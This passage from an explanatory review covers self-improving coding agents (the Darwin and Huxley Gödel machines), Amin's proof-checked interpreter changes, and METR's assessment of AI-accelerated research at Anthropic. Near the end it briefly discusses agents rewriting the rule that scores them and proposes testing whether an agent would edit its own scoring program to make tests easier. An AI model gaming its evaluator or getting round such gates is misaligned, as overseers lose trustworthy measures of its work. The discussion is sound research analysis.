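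Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two variants. In the first, the original agent wrote all the changes, so improved agents never modified themselves. In the second, there was no archive, and the system always built on the latest version. Both variants did worse than the full system. The first result matters more for theory because it suggests that agents that were better at coding were also better at improving agents.

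The step that picks parents and manages the archive is fixed, so the agents cannot rewrite the rule used to judge them. This meets the condition that Wang, Dorchen and Jin set for their gates. Zhang and colleagues describe letting the system change this step as future work. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes newer systems, including Hyperagents, that can also edit their own procedure for making changes. Any guarantee for such a system would have to hold even if the system changed the procedure that enforces it.

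### The Huxley Gödel Machine

The Darwin machine relies on the assumption that agents with better test scores also have better descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026) that this is only weakly true. They built a system that rates an agent by its whole line of descent, an idea they took from the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word "clade" for an ancestor and all its descendants.

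The system adds up the tests that an agent and its descendants have passed and divides by the number they have taken. In this invented example, each agent has three children:

| Agent | Its own tests | Its children's tests | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 passed | 6 of 30 passed | 36% |
| B | 8 of 20 passed | 20 of 30 passed | 56% |

The Darwin machine would favour A as a parent because A has the higher score, while the Huxley machine would favour B. The Huxley machine chooses partly at random, so that agents with few test results can still be picked. At each step it also decides whether to create a new agent or run one more test on an existing one, so it can avoid testing a poor agent at length.

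Wang, Piękos and colleagues compared the two machines with a third, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which always builds on its best agent so far. All three started from the same agent and could run up to 800 tests. The correlations show how well each system's measure predicted the score of an agent's best descendant, and they give more weight to predictions based on more tests.

| System | Correlation, SWE-bench / Polyglot | SWE-bench score, from 40% | Polyglot score, from 20.3% | Processor hours, SWE-bench / Polyglot |
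|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 / 0.27 | 50.0% | 25.4% | Did not finish / 572 |
| Darwin | 0.29 / 0.38 | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1,231 / 2,385 |
| Huxley | 0.78 / 0.63 | 56.7% | 30.5% | 517 / 347 |

The savings in time are large, but the differences in score are small. The SWE-bench comparison used only 60 tasks, and the Huxley machine solved two more than the Darwin machine. The size of the Huxley machine's advantage in prediction also depends on the weighting. Without weighting, the SWE-bench correlations are 0.51 for the Huxley machine and 0.41 for the Darwin machine.

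In a longer run with all 500 tasks and 8,000 tests, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The two-gate rule would have rejected even this entire gain as a single change, because with 500 examples and a capacity of just 1, the formula above requires a gain of more than 21 points. But the rule is designed for the worst case, and a test on new tasks gives better evidence that the improvement was real. The final agent solved 40.1% of 207 tasks from a related collection that the system had never used, compared with 34.8% for the original agent.

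A leading agent designed by people, using the same language model, solved 39.6% of those 207 tasks, one fewer than the agent from Wang, Piękos and colleagues. They describe their agent as human-level, which is fair if that means about equal to the human-designed agent on this benchmark.

They also noticed that timing slightly distorted the scores. Their system runs many tests at once, and easy tasks tend to finish first, so agents with few results looked better than they were. Many agents passed their first ten tasks and then did much worse. The distortion had almost disappeared after 50 tests. It is milder than the decline in the example by Moser and colleagues, but both occur because the score depends on when answers arrive.

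### How the Huxley machine relates to the ideal one

The main theorem in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* gives a theoretical justification for the measure. An agent's promise here means the expected score of the final agent that the search will select from its clade. The theorem states that, under certain assumptions, anyone who knew every agent's true promise could do exactly what a Gödel machine would do.

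The proof is short. In this setting, a Gödel machine must choose whether to continue from a parent or its child. The final agent will be the chosen program or one of its descendants, so its expected score is the promise of the chosen program. A Gödel machine chooses by proving which option has the higher expected score, and someone who knows the promise of both programs can make the same choice by comparing them.

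The assumptions make the problem much easier than Schmidhuber's original one:

- Only the final agent's score matters, and rewards along the way count for nothing.
- The machine can repeat any test under the same conditions.
- The machine's axioms completely describe how the score works.
- Each rewrite uses one unit of a known budget.
- Searching for proofs uses none of the budget.

The last assumption ignores the computation that made the original machine impractical, so the theorem is an unbounded analysis. It identifies the right quantity to estimate, as Shannon's ideal chess program did for the value of a position, but it does not bound the loss from using a rough estimate. The Huxley machine's estimate is rough because it uses the average results of descendants that already exist, whereas the true promise depends on the best of those still to come.

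### Rewrites that carry their own proofs

Some recent work still requires proof. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) proposes that a program should accept changes to itself only if they come with proofs that a computer can check. She argues that this is now practical because proof-checking software has improved and language models can write both the change and its proof. A small, separate program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the model.

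Amin built an example around an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. A user can change the interpreter while it is running, but only with a proof in Lean that the change is a conservative extension, meaning that everything that worked before still gives the same result. One change lets a number act as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The old interpreter could not evaluate such an expression, and (+ 1 2) still gives 3, so the proof exists and the system accepts the change. Another change would double every numerical result, turning 3 into 6, so no valid proof exists and the system rejects it.

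These proofs are feasible because they establish much less than a Gödel machine's proofs would. They show that a change breaks nothing, but not that it is worth making, and they don't require a model of the outside world or a prediction of future rewards. The condition is also strict enough to rule out correcting a mistake in the interpreter if the correction changed an existing result.

The example has several levels, each with its own gate, and a user can change the conditions at one gate if the gate above approves. This resembles the hierarchies in the tiling papers, where each theory justifies trust in another. Amin's open questions include the logic of these repeated steps and which kinds of program and gate can never work together. For now, the proof checker stays fixed, which avoids the Löbian obstacle because the program never has to approve a replacement for the checker it trusts.

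### Self-improvement inside a company

The Darwin and Huxley machines leave their language models unchanged. At AI companies, people train new models with help from existing ones. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, examines how much this help speeds up the work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

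METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

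METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, the pace without AI's contribution would be about 1.2. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

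Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The single-agent models do not describe this process, because they have one parent that decides whether to build a successor, whereas at a company many people and many copies of several models contribute to the decision. How much AI speeds up research also depends on the work AI doesn't do, which has no equivalent in a Gödel machine. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code, and AI makes that half eight times faster. If the other half takes as long as before, research overall becomes only about 1.8 times faster. The gain could be larger if researchers can make up for a shortage of other work by running more code.

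People also act as a gate, a case the impossibility theorem of Moser and colleagues does not cover, but they too have to rely on uncertain measurements. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for risks from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

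### Which predictions the systems test

METR measured the speed of improvement, not whether each model keeps the goals of the one before, so its assessment has little bearing on the tiling problem. The coding agents are more like the toy cases, but they test only some of the predictions.

| Prediction from a toy case | Evidence from the coding agents |
|---|---|
| The value of a rewrite depends on the later rewrites it makes possible | Some support: results from a whole clade predicted later success better than an agent's own score |
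| A test score can rise while true quality falls | Tested in part: the Huxley machine's final agent also improved on unseen tasks |
| Small errors in choosing successors can grow until the agent is useless | Not tested: the archive keeps earlier agents, so a bad successor never takes over for good |
| An agent that judges the future by its present goal will keep that goal | Not tested: the agents cannot change the benchmark that scores them |
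| An agent that requires proof cannot approve an equally strong successor | Not tested: the agents do not use proofs |

The third and fourth predictions would be fairly easy to test. A researcher could remove the archive, give each new agent permanent control and watch for a decline over many generations. Zhang and colleagues partly did this when they ran a version without an archive, but they ran it for too few rounds to show much about a chain of thousands. A researcher could also let an agent edit a copy of its own scoring program and record whether it makes the test easier. Testing the fifth prediction requires an agent that acts only with proof, and Amin's interpreter could become one if its users could propose a new proof checker.
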